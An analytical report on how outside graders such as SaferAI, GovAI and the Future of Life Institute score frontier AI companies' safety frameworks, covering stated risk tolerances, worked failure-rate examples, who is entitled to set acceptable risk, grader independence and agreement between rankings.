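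Stelling and colleagues scored companies on how well they define a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the rest were below 10%. Meta did best because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent for each kind of risk, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. This earned it 75% on the criterion for describing a tolerance in words. Google DeepMind got only 10% on that criterion because it wrote of "severe harm" without defining it. It also declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, saying its thresholds there were still exploratory.

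Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, apparently without closing the gap. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. These recommendations are only indirect evidence about risk tolerances. A company could make its thresholds measurable without stating a tolerance, because a score on a laboratory test is measurable but isn't a probability of harm.

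### How the schemes treat it

Only SaferAI's scheme has separate criteria for risk tolerance. Its scorers check whether a company describes its tolerance in words, states it as a severity combined with a probability, and shows that its safeguards keep the remaining risk below that level. They reward a company mostly for stating its limit clearly, and much less for choosing a strict one. A company that openly accepted a 1 in 10 chance each year of 1,000 deaths could do well on the criterion about severity and probability. It would lose marks under another criterion if it didn't justify departing from industry norms, but it could still score higher than a company that set no limit.

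In the AI Safety Index, risk tolerance is a small part of the indicator on risk analysis, so readers can learn almost nothing about it from a company's letter grade. GovAI's split into effectiveness, adherence and assurance presupposes a tolerance, but none of its 21 indicators covers whether a company states one. As part of credibility, however, Alaga and colleagues want graders to look at the evidence behind a company's choice of risk thresholds. One grader could therefore mark a company down for having none, while another might grade only its threat models and safeguards.

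### From a tolerance to a safeguard

An invented example shows what a tolerance is for. Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model enables an attack that kills 1,000 people. It expects 20 groups a year to seek the model's help. The safeguards fail against 1% of them, and a group that gets past the safeguards has a 1% chance of carrying out the attack. The expected number of attacks is

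20 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.002 a year

or one every 500 years. That may sound rare, but it is twenty times what the company accepts. If the company can't change how many groups try or how often they succeed afterwards, it has to reduce the failure rate of its safeguards to

0.0001 / (20 × 0.01) = 0.0005, or 0.05%

The safeguards can therefore fail against no more than 1 group in 2,000, whereas at present they fail against 1 in 100. SaferAI uses this reasoning to link a KRI to a KCI, and it requires a stated tolerance. A different tolerance would give a very different target, even with the same attackers and the same model.

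| Accepted chance of the attack each year | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The invented commitment about pathogens also allowed a failure rate of 1 in 100, since it required hired attackers to fail in 99 of 100 attempts. On these figures, a company that adopted it would accept a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe each year, or about 2% over a decade, perhaps without anyone there having calculated it. Stelling and colleagues argue more generally that a company's choice of safeguards implies a risk tolerance even when the company states none, and that outsiders can't easily examine an unstated tolerance.

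Limits in other industries offer some guidance on whether 1 in 10,000 is reasonable, but they differ. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British regulator considers a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, a Swiss regulator considers even 1 in a billion unacceptable. To reach 1 in a billion, the company in the example would need safeguards that failed against only 1 group in 200 million, which nobody could demonstrate by testing.

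A tolerance also has to cover a definite set of risks. American regulators used to limit the risks from a rocket launch's debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. They later replaced these limits with a single one of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same total. An AI company could make its tolerance look stricter by splitting it into separate limits. If it held each of ten risks to 1 in 10,000 a year, the total would be about 1 in 1,000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies tend to judge risks one at a time, and often don't say how they would decide whether the total is acceptable.

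The period over which a company counts risk also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months may suit the business cycle of AI companies, but they note that developing a biological weapon can take several years. A company that counts only harm within a year of release might leave out most of that risk.

### The case for writing it down

A stated tolerance makes it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards. Suppose the company in the example has reached its target failure rate of 0.05%, but customers complain that the model refuses too many harmless questions. The company loosens its filters and the failure rate rises to 0.1%. This doubles the risk, so the company would have to make up for it elsewhere or publicly raise its tolerance to 1 in 5,000. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider who reads that the safeguards now stop 99.9% of attackers, down from 99.95%,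 might consider the change trivial.

Once a company has spent a large sum on training a model, its managers have a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk they have measured is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the limit beforehand makes this harder. They also expect the company to be more likely to act on its risk estimates if it has decided in advance what a high estimate means.

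A company can use a risk tolerance to make its decisions more consistent. For instance, its threshold for hacking ability might allow a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths, while its threshold for biological knowledge allows only a 1 in 100,000 chance. Staff might not notice the difference, because nobody can directly compare scores on a hacking test and a biology test. Once they express both thresholds as a probability of deaths, they can see that they may be neglecting the hacking risk. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates alone, without setting a limit.

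The main benefit for outsiders is knowing what they disagree with the company about. A critic of the company in the example could argue that more than 20 groups will try, that the safeguards are worse than the company thinks, or that nobody should accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths. The first two are factual claims, which better evidence might settle, and the last is a value judgement. If the company says only that its safeguards are "adequate", a critic can't tell which of these points is in dispute.

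Regulators could also set a limit without prescribing particular safeguards, which would be useful while the technology is changing quickly. Companies would have a reason to find cheaper or better ways of meeting the limit. But regulators would have to check each company's risk estimates, and might need to produce their own.

### Can anyone know the probabilities?

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. Few relevant incidents have occurred, and the necessary knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and about society's weak points.

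The numbers in the example could easily be wrong by enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose the company has achieved a failure rate of 0.05%, but the number of attempts could be anywhere from 5 to 80 a year, and the chance of success afterwards anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. In the best case, the yearly risk is

5 × 0.0005 × 0.002 = 0.000005

and in the worst case it is

80 × 0.0005 × 0.05 = 0.002

The safeguards might therefore be twenty times better than the company needs or twenty times too weak.

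Even the failure rate is hard to establish, although the company can test it. By a standard statistical rule, testers would need about 6,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.05%. The rule holds only if the attempts are independent and resemble those of real attackers, who may share any trick that works.

Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds because companies can test those with much less uncertainty. A risk estimate above the risk threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests, instead of stopping automatically. Risk thresholds could play a larger role as estimates improve.

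This compromise is sensible, but it loses some of the benefit of setting a tolerance, because managers who want to launch a model can argue that other considerations outweigh the limit.

A simpler reply to the objection is that a tolerance is a choice, not an estimate. Before a hospital has counted how many operations are done on the wrong patient, it can decide to accept no more than one in 100,000. An AI company can likewise decide how much risk to accept before it can measure that risk well. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the company meets its tolerance, so they should treat it as a statement of intent, which is still more than most companies have provided.

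### False precision, convenient estimates and lawsuits

Numbers can also look more reliable than they are. "1 in 10,000" sounds like a measurement, even if it rests on guesses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use it to compare different kinds of risk. A company can reduce this problem by giving ranges. The EU's Code of Practice allows this for risk estimates, with one range for the probability and another for the damage in euros.

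The Code also allows estimates in words, such as "moderate". Words avoid false precision, but two people can agree that a risk is "low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in a million. A wide range is probably better than a single figure or an adjective, since it shows readers both the rough size of the risk and how unsure the company is.

A firm limit may also tempt companies to understate risks, because it makes it harder to argue that a high risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about separate steps of a biological attack: the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. No single expert would then decide the result, but small biases would still multiply. If each of the five experts underestimated the chance of their step by a fifth, the combined estimate would be about a third of the true figure (0.8⁵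 ≈ 0.33). It would help to include experts whom the company neither employs nor pays.

Stating a risk tolerance can also expose a company to legal trouble. After an attack, a lawyer for the victims could read out a document in which the company had accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack. That would sound terrible in court even if the figure was stricter than in many other industries. Stelling and colleagues reply that such exposure is part of accountability. This explains why the public should want a stated tolerance, but it gives a company's lawyers no reason to agree to one. The first company to state a tolerance may take on a legal risk that competitors without one avoid, so a rule that applied to all of them would probably work better than waiting for volunteers.

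Some people object that a general-purpose model has too many consequences for any company to answer for them all. Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting the risk tolerance to certain harms. The case for including a harm is especially strong when a single event could cause it on a large scale and no downstream business could be held responsible. The tolerance would then cover harm from a biological attack, for example, but could leave out job losses caused by AI.

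Deciding how much risk is acceptable is also very hard, because it depends on questions such as how much a life is worth and how much future generations count. But companies already make such decisions when they release models. Even their published definitions of severe harm imply such judgments. xAI's definition lists 100 deaths alongside $1 billion in damage, which taken literally values a life at $10 million. OpenAI's figures imply a much higher sum per person, though they are too vague to calculate it exactly. Perhaps neither company meant to put a price on a life, but stating how much risk they accept would at least make them think about it.

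### What nuclear regulators and the EU ask for

Some industries use more than one risk threshold. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of further ones would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

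The middle band gives an operator a reason to keep improving after it has met the upper limit. Suppose an AI company had the same two lines for its 1,000-death attack and estimated the yearly chance at 1 in 20,000. A single limit of 1 in 10,000 would let it stop there, but with two lines it would have to adopt a cheap filter that halved the risk, though not necessarily one that made the model useless for medical research. The band also makes errors near the upper line matter a little less, since a company just below it still has work to do. Critics say that the principle is vague, makes people too averse to risk and stifles innovation. The phrase "grossly disproportionate" is certainly open to dispute when a company's own revenue is part of the cost.

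American nuclear regulators use their safety goals less directly, to help decide whether plants need new safety requirements. Koessler and colleagues propose that AI companies use a risk tolerance in a similar way, to help set capability thresholds.

The EU's Code calls for companies to explain what level of risk they consider acceptable, but does not seem to require a number. Under Commitment 4, signatories specify criteria for accepting systemic risks, the Code's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models, and use them to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model. Measure 4.1 gives the details. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) describes the risk tiers the Code calls for as measurable, set in advance and defined by what a model can do.

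A tier defined this way is more like a capability threshold than a risk tolerance. A company could probably comply by listing the abilities that would put a model in each tier, without stating a probability of harm. However, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires the company to justify its criteria in its framework and to outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. Justifying a tier is difficult without some idea of how much risk would remain, so the AI Office could reasonably ask for a figure.

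The Code also requires a safety margin when companies apply their criteria. The margin must allow for models that improve after testing, tests that fail to show a model's full ability, and attackers who get round the safeguards. In the worked example, a company that wanted a fivefold margin would aim for a failure rate of 0.01% instead of 0.05%. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, companies often leave such margins out. A margin is also hard to judge if the company hasn't stated a tolerance, because nobody can tell how far below the limit it is staying.

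### Measuring risk against competitors

Some companies instead use a marginal-risk clause, which lets them judge their risk, or relax their safeguards, relative to what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework had such a clause, and so did Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite. Anthropic reasoned that if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add only a little risk. It promised that if it used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind added a marginal-risk clause in the third version of its framework, so Stelling and colleagues lowered its score for how well it defines a risk tolerance.

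The argument for these clauses is that a fixed limit can hurt a careful company without protecting anyone. If criminals can get the same help from a rival's model, they lose little when one company withholds its model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

The risk a second dangerous model adds depends on whether its safeguards fail for the same groups as the first model's. Suppose a rival has released a model that is just as helpful to the 20 groups in the example, with safeguards that also fail 1% of the time. If the same groups would get past both sets of safeguards, the second model adds no attacks. But if the safeguards fail independently and every group tries both models, the chance of getting past at least one is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. Expected attacks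 then rise from 0.002 to almost 0.004 a year, so a company that called its contribution negligible because a rival had equally weak safeguards would have nearly doubled the danger.

When AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think it usually makes sense to measure the increase in risk, since a company isn't responsible for attacks that would have happened anyway. They want companies to express the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. The right baseline is less clear. Companies have used human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models, and the choice can determine whether a release looks dangerous or harmless.

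A baseline that moves with the industry can also hide a large increase in total risk. Suppose each new release by any company raises total risk by 10%, and every company considers that increase acceptable. After twenty releases, total risk is about 6.7 times (1.1²⁰) what it was, even though every company has followed its rule. Koessler and colleagues also worry that each company will behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

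European transport regulators seem to avoid this with a relative rule that requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. If a railway becomes safer, the next one has to match it, so standards should rise over time. The rule works best when the existing system has a long safety record. A marginal-risk clause can lower standards instead, because it may compare a model with a competitor's that nobody considers safe enough.

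A fixed baseline would stop the standard from drifting. OpenAI's capability thresholds, for example, compare the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021. But the comparison becomes dated. By 2030, a model might greatly exceed the 2021 tools and still give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, and the company would have to pay for safeguards that protected hardly anyone.

Companies could instead publish both the total risk, compared with a fixed tolerance, and the risk that their own model adds. A company might still release a model because its competitors were careless, but it would have to admit that the total risk was too high. Anthropic has accepted part of this, since its Risk Reports must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. But the word "significant" lets the company decide how much risk is too much after it has seen the risk.

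## Who is entitled to set the acceptable level of risk, and does any scheme ask?

A company could remove this freedom by publishing a firm limit on risk before it trains a model. The limit might be a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Outsiders would then know what risk the company accepts, but they might still object that it had no right to accept that risk on their behalf. The company's owners and staff get much of the benefit, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model.

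Cost-benefit analysis can hide this problem. Suppose a model earns its developer $5 billion a year, and the developer values a life at $10 million, the figure that xAI's definition of severe harm implies. An attack that killed 1,000 people would cost $10 billion, so the developer could accept up to a 50% chance of such an attack every year and still break even (0.5 × $10 billion = $5 billion). Hardly anyone outside the company would accept that. Counting the benefits to users, such as new medicines, would make the calculation more complete but would justify even more risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to dangerous and highly uncertain activities, and to harms nobody can quantify.

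Some other standard tools start from how much loss the organisation itself can withstand. "Risk bearing capacity", for instance, is the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than $100 billion. If its model caused $300 billion of damage, other people would bear at least two thirds of the loss, and the company's capacity doesn't measure how much they can withstand.

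### Four tests of a legitimate decision

A decision about acceptable risk has process legitimacy if the people who made it were entitled to, and did so in a way that those exposed to the risk could accept. Four tests make this easier to check.

Someone with a recognised right to decide for the people at risk should set the acceptable level of that risk. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Under the Seoul commitments, AI companies are expected only to seek outside input, which is a much weaker requirement than getting outside permission.

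The people at risk should have a say before anyone decides how much risk is acceptable, but it can be hard to work out who they are. For self-driving cars, the standard IEEE 7010 lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates as well as drivers. A model that could help someone make a pathogen puts practically everyone at risk, so most people could take part only through elected representatives or a representative sample.

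Whoever sets the acceptable level of risk should give reasons that outsiders can dispute. A company might say that it chose 1 in 10,000 because British nuclear regulators use that figure as an upper limit. A critic could reply that the British figure is for the death of one member of the public, not the deaths of 1,000 people. If the company says only that its leadership found the risk acceptable, critics have no reasoning to dispute.

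People who object to the decision should be able to have it reviewed by someone with the power to change it, ideally before the release, and an email address for comments doesn't provide that.

A company could invite 200 randomly chosen citizens to discuss its risk tolerance, publish a careful account of its reasons, and then ignore their recommendations. It would do well on public reasons, poorly on authority, and somewhere in between on participation. The four tests assess whether people have good grounds to accept a decision even if they would have chosen differently. A risk level that passes all four can still be unwise, since even a legislature that follows a faultless procedure can accept too much risk.

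### What the schemes cover

| Test | SaferAI's criteria | GovAI's rubric | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Regulators' input into the tolerance, but not their permission | Nothing | Nothing direct; corporate structure comes closest |
| Participation | Public consultation on the tolerance | Review by experts | One indicator mentions public buy-in |
| Public reasons | Justification for accepting more risk than other industries do | Rationales for commitments | Little beyond SaferAI's components |
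| Challenge | Board oversight, internal challenge, whistleblowing | Expert review and audits | Mostly whistleblowing |

SaferAI comes closest to addressing this question, with two criteria on how a company sets its risk tolerance. For one, the scorer looks for a structured process for getting public input and for conditions under which the company must seek input from regulators. For the other, the scorer checks whether a company that accepts more risk than industries such as nuclear power or aviation has justified this, for example with a cost-benefit analysis.

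The twelve companies received 24 scores on these two criteria, and 23 were zero. Google DeepMind received the only other score, 10%, because its framework says that research and information from industry forums inform its thresholds. Even that seems generous, since neither research papers nor other companies represent the public.

A company could get full marks on both criteria and still make the whole decision itself, because it has to consult people but doesn't have to follow their advice. Comparing the risk with other industries' norms gives the acceptable level a little more authority, at least where a public regulator set the norm, as in aviation. But a company can justify departing from the norm with a cost-benefit analysis, which could have the same flaw as the calculation above.

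The two criteria also make up only 1.75% of SaferAI's total score (0.20 × 0.35 × 0.25), so full marks on both would raise Anthropic from 34% to about 36%. A company earns more, 2.5%, for having a committee of its own board oversee risk decisions than for consulting the public and regulators and justifying its risk tolerance.

Senior managers usually have the final say. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, makes the company's leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". Anthropic's 2025 policy left the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, but the third refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell from the framework which body decides.

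Some companies have a check on management. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, which helped earn the company 90% on board oversight, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust earned Anthropic 75% for oversight from outside the board. These bodies may well prevent reckless releases. But each is part of its company's own structure, and a member of the public who thinks the company accepts too much risk has no right to bring a complaint to either.

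In GovAI's rubric, external scrutiny means that independent experts review whether the framework is effective and auditors check whether the company follows it. The experts and auditors could do their work perfectly and confirm that a company keeps its risk at 1 in 100 a year, as it planned, but none of the rubric's 21 indicators covers who chose that figure.

This is surprising, because Alaga and colleagues conclude that companies should not "grade their own homework" and that governments should ultimately judge whether frameworks are adequate, with input from academia and civil society. But if a government judges a framework against the company's own risk tolerance, the company still chooses the standard it has to meet. Their argument seems to require that governments also set the risk tolerance, or at least approve it.

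The AI Safety Index's indicators on whistleblowing and on whether a company's legal structure puts safety before profit are mainly about accountability. A whistleblower can reveal that a company has secretly broken its own risk limit, but has nothing to reveal if the company openly adopted a reckless limit and kept to it.

The index panel's view of the Chinese companies shows that a legitimate way of setting acceptable risk may not be a safe one. The Future of Life Institute says that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek should move beyond deferring to regulation, because leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" about existential risk. This criticism is fair if the guidance doesn't cover the gravest dangers. But a company that lets its government decide how much risk is acceptable has a better claim to authority than one that decides alone, at least over people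 who accept that the government speaks for them. A grader who cares about both legitimacy and safety would have to give separate marks for following public decisions and for going beyond them.

### Should companies decide and disclose?

The best argument for leaving the decision with companies is that they know the most and can react fastest. A company may discover a dangerous ability in a model weeks before any regulator hears about it. Nobody yet knows which practices will work, and Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible frameworks may be appropriate if their purpose is to help companies learn. If companies also disclose what they decide, customers can leave, investors can sell and voters can demand a law.

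Disclosure helps least when people can't avoid the risk. A hospital that dislikes a company's risk tolerance can buy a different model, but its patients can't opt out of an epidemic that the first company's model helped to cause. Companies also disclose little about models they use only internally, which are often the most advanced. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that far less is known about how companies make decisions about internal use than about public releases, and that some researchers suspect companies may largely lack formal rules for internal use.

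Companies have called for restraint without settling who should decide. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support depended on several companies in several countries stopping together under verifiable terms. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would adjudicate.

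### Should experts decide?

Most people, including most legislators, have no idea whether a model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Specialists can at least make an informed estimate, notice when two risks interact and apply the same standard to every company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* leans towards specialists on the question of how to decide whether all of a model's risks together are acceptable. It assigns this question to companies' safety and policy teams, researchers, specialists in the relevant fields and standards bodies, but not to regulators or the people at risk.

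Being able to estimate a risk doesn't give experts the right to accept it for others. A virologist can estimate the chance of an attack much better than a bus driver can, but has no better claim to decide whether faster medical research is worth that chance. The British and Swiss limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people differ by at least a thousandfold, which suggests how much such limits depend on values. The two limits cover different activities, but it is hard to believe engineering alone explains the gap.

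Also, only a few well-resourced organisations can evaluate frontier models rigorously, so a panel of the best-informed experts would probably include many people who work for AI companies, used to work for them or rely on them for access to models.

### Should legislatures or regulators decide?

If each of the twelve companies with a framework accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, the public would face a yearly chance of about 1 in 830. Someone has to consider that total, and no company can set it. A legislature can, because a law can bind every company at once, and it can divide the total among them. It could do so through what Alaga and colleagues call a goals-based approach, in which companies must keep risks acceptable and regulators judge whether their frameworks achieve this. Voters can then remove the people who chose the limit, which they can't do when a chief executive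 chooses it.

Governments can also act quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. OpenAI's Sol model later came under similar restrictions. The department's authority was much clearer than a company's would have been. But a government can use such an order to decide what happens to one model without specifying what level of risk would have been acceptable, and the public is unlikely to see the evidence behind it.

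The main objection is that regulators may be poorly informed and have interests of their own. They depend on companies for much of their evidence, and a government that wants AI for its armed forces also benefits from the technology. According to the Future of Life Institute, between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses, so governments are increasingly their customers. A national regulator's decisions also affect people abroad who can't vote in its country. An epidemic started with the help of an American model could kill people in Kenya, whose government had no part in setting the risk limit.

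### Should the public deliberate?

If everyone bears the risk and the decision is partly about values, the people at risk have the strongest claim to make it. A deliberative panel could bring together a few hundred people who resemble the wider population, give them time with experts from several sides and ask them what chance of catastrophe they would accept for which benefits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites evidence that involving affected people leads to fairer definitions of the problem, and it points to 2025 proposals for the public to help set thresholds, for instance through panels that represent different interests.

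Nobody has shown that this works for frontier AI. The same paper finds that methods for involving affected people systematically are still limited and that organisations make little use of them. Whoever writes the briefing papers can steer the result, and a panel can't easily judge a biological risk if the best evidence is secret. Companies may also use panels just for show. Some researchers have a similar worry, which they call "pluralism washing", about attempts to build many people's values into AI systems without changing who holds power.

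These views are more compatible than they seem, because setting a limit involves several tasks. A legislature could fix the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe after hearing from a public panel. Experts could then estimate which model abilities would exceed it, and companies could choose the safeguards. But the legislature needs the experts' estimates before it can know what its limit would require people to give up. If staying below 1 in a million meant giving up most medical uses of AI, many people would want to reconsider the limit, so the tasks can't be done strictly in order. Even so, this arrangement would do better on all four tests than a decision made inside one company.

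A grader could assess part of this now by checking whether a framework says who set the risk tolerance, who had a say, what the reasons were and who can overturn it. A framework that said the chief executive chose the tolerance alone would at least be clear about who decided.

### How independent are the graders?

Nobody elected the graders either, but they need less authority than a company does, because publishing a low grade doesn't expose anyone to a catastrophe. They do need to be fair, and people need to be able to check that they are. Alaga and colleagues expect public grades to push companies to improve, especially when people see the grading as legitimate.

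SaferAI helped to write G42's framework and then scored it. G42 came third of the twelve companies with 24%, just ahead of Meta with 21%, and second on risk governance. The scorers may have favoured their own organisation's work. Even fair scorers who believe that a company needs a management risk committee would probably recommend one when helping with a framework and reward it when grading the result. G42 scored 90% for its risk committee, while the next best company scored 25%.

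This also affects SaferAI's argument that companies could do much better by copying one another. G42's risk committee raises the score a company could reach by copying its peers by about 4 percentage points for governance but only about 1 overall, so the argument still holds. But if SaferAI suggested the committee, it is weaker evidence of what companies choose to do without a grader's help.

Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection in two footnotes. They publish their reasons for the scores, so a sceptic can check G42's scores against the text. G42 also got zero on both criteria about how a company sets its tolerance, which isn't what one would expect from crude favouritism. However, in describing the scoring process, they don't mention that anyone who had worked on G42's framework stood aside. Having an outsider score it would have been a stronger safeguard.

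The Future of Life Institute has a different problem, which is that it campaigns on the subject it grades. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's had signed. Fifteen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also signed, but none of those companies' leaders had.

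A company might refuse to sign because it is reckless, or because it thinks a ban would be unenforceable or would favour less careful developers. The indicator doesn't separate these reasons, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with a policy. The indicator is also one of the few places in any of the schemes where the public's consent comes up, but it gives credit for supporting a ban rather than for letting the public decide.

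The indicator probably has little effect on the grades, and reviewers can ignore it. If they weighted all ten indicators under information sharing equally, the difference between an A and an F on this one would change a company's overall score by 4.0 × 1/10 × 1/6, or about 0.07. That is enough to overturn Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud, but too little to change any other position in the ranking.

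The Future of Life Institute guards against bias in the index mainly by having different people collect the evidence and give the grades. It says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. But its staff still choose the indicators and the reviewers. Of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger founded Evitable and initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. Strong convictions can influence a grade as much as a financial conflict of interest can.

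The field is also small. Robert Trager, who joined the panel in 2026, holds a post at GovAI, which published the three-way rubric. He also wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* with a large group that included three people from SaferAI. The three schemes therefore come from overlapping communities, though there is nothing improper about this.

Auditors face stronger pressures than any of these graders, because the company they audit often selects them, pays them and defines their task, and may be able to block what they publish. Researchers have proposed paying for audits from a common fund, having regulators keep a list of auditors and rotate them, making auditors publicly declare their conflicts of interest, and giving them a legal right to publish critical findings. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute already publish criticism of companies without asking permission.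 They could adopt a form of rotation by exchanging some of their scoring with other groups. The institute could also publish its grades with and without the indicator on superintelligence.

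## Do the schemes agree on which companies do well, and how much depends on the weights?

The schemes agree fairly well on which companies are ahead, but the exact order depends on choices about weights and averaging that other careful graders might have made differently. Because the schemes share people and evidence, their agreement is also less convincing than agreement between independent schemes would be.

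### Five companies in common

Nobody has published grades under GovAI's rubric, so the main comparison is between SaferAI's percentages and the AI Safety Index. Five companies have frameworks that both SaferAI and the Summer 2026 index graded. AI Lab Watch, which scored what companies were doing about extreme risks, covered the same five in July 2025.

| Company | SaferAI, framework | Index, framework | Index, overall | AI Lab Watch |
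|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | 3% |

On frameworks, SaferAI and the index differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement, with 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies, the correlation is

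1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.9

Only five of the 120 possible orders of five companies would agree this well or better, so pure coincidence is unlikely. But the correlation is sensitive to small changes in the rankings, and would have been 0.7 if the index panel had also put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. The index doesn't cover G42 or Microsoft, so we can't tell whether the panel would have agreed with SaferAI about them.

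The panel also worked partly from evidence that SaferAI supplied, so if SaferAI's researchers overlooked a passage, the panel may never have seen it.

The graders also read different documents. The Future of Life Institute gave its panel version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework and a new framework that Meta published in April 2026. Stelling and colleagues had graded older versions of all three. Only OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks were the same in both assessments. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so its March figures are not its latest.

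Schemes that agree on the order can still disagree on how good the frameworks are. SaferAI gives Anthropic about a third of the available marks. The index's B-minus is worth 2.7 on a scale where an A is 4.0, or about two thirds. The best framework in the industry might therefore look poor to someone who saw only SaferAI's score and decent to someone who saw only the index. The two scales set different standards, and SaferAI's is deliberately aspirational.

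The index's ranking also changed between editions. In December 2025, xAI came fourth and Meta sixth (Fortune, 2025). Seven months later, xAI had fallen to seventh and Meta had risen to fourth. For the five companies in the table, the rank correlation between the two editions' overall results is 0.9, so the index changed between editions about as much as it differs from SaferAI on frameworks, where the correlation is also 0.9.

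### Why Meta does better with SaferAI

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree most widely. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score (20% against 5%, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues). Stelling and colleagues say the gap exists because they grade only explicit commitments in frameworks. Other assessments also count safety research and model cards. They found that Meta commits to more explicit risk modelling and describes its monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind uses more optional wording.

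AI Lab Watch's category scores support this explanation. Google DeepMind got 29% for risk assessment and Meta got 1%. For boosting safety research, they got 56% and 28%. With the AI Lab Watch weights, those two categories account for

0.27 × 28 + 0.14 × 28 = 11.5 points

of a gap of about 16. Both categories mostly reward work a company has done, which SaferAI's method ignores.

The explanation fits SaferAI's own scores less well. Meta has better risk modelling but is only one point ahead on risk identification as a whole (23% to 22%), partly because Google DeepMind covers more kinds of risk. Monitoring is part of risk treatment, where Google DeepMind is seven points ahead. Meta's overall lead comes mainly from risk analysis, where it scores 27% to Google DeepMind's 21%.

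Meta's lead over Google DeepMind depends on SaferAI's equal weights. If risk treatment counted for more than about 32% of the total, and the other three shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would pass Meta and SaferAI's order would match the index's.

The index's reviewers may have weighted the evidence in roughly this way. They credited Google DeepMind for linking its security measures to RAND's levels, which falls under risk treatment. They praised Meta's threat modelling but found its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks. Because the reviewers had no fixed weights and were reading newer frameworks, it's impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the weights and how much from the newer text.

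### Who comes first?

Anthropic leads both SaferAI's ranking and the index, but its lead in the first is much less secure. These are the two leading companies' scores on SaferAI's dimensions:

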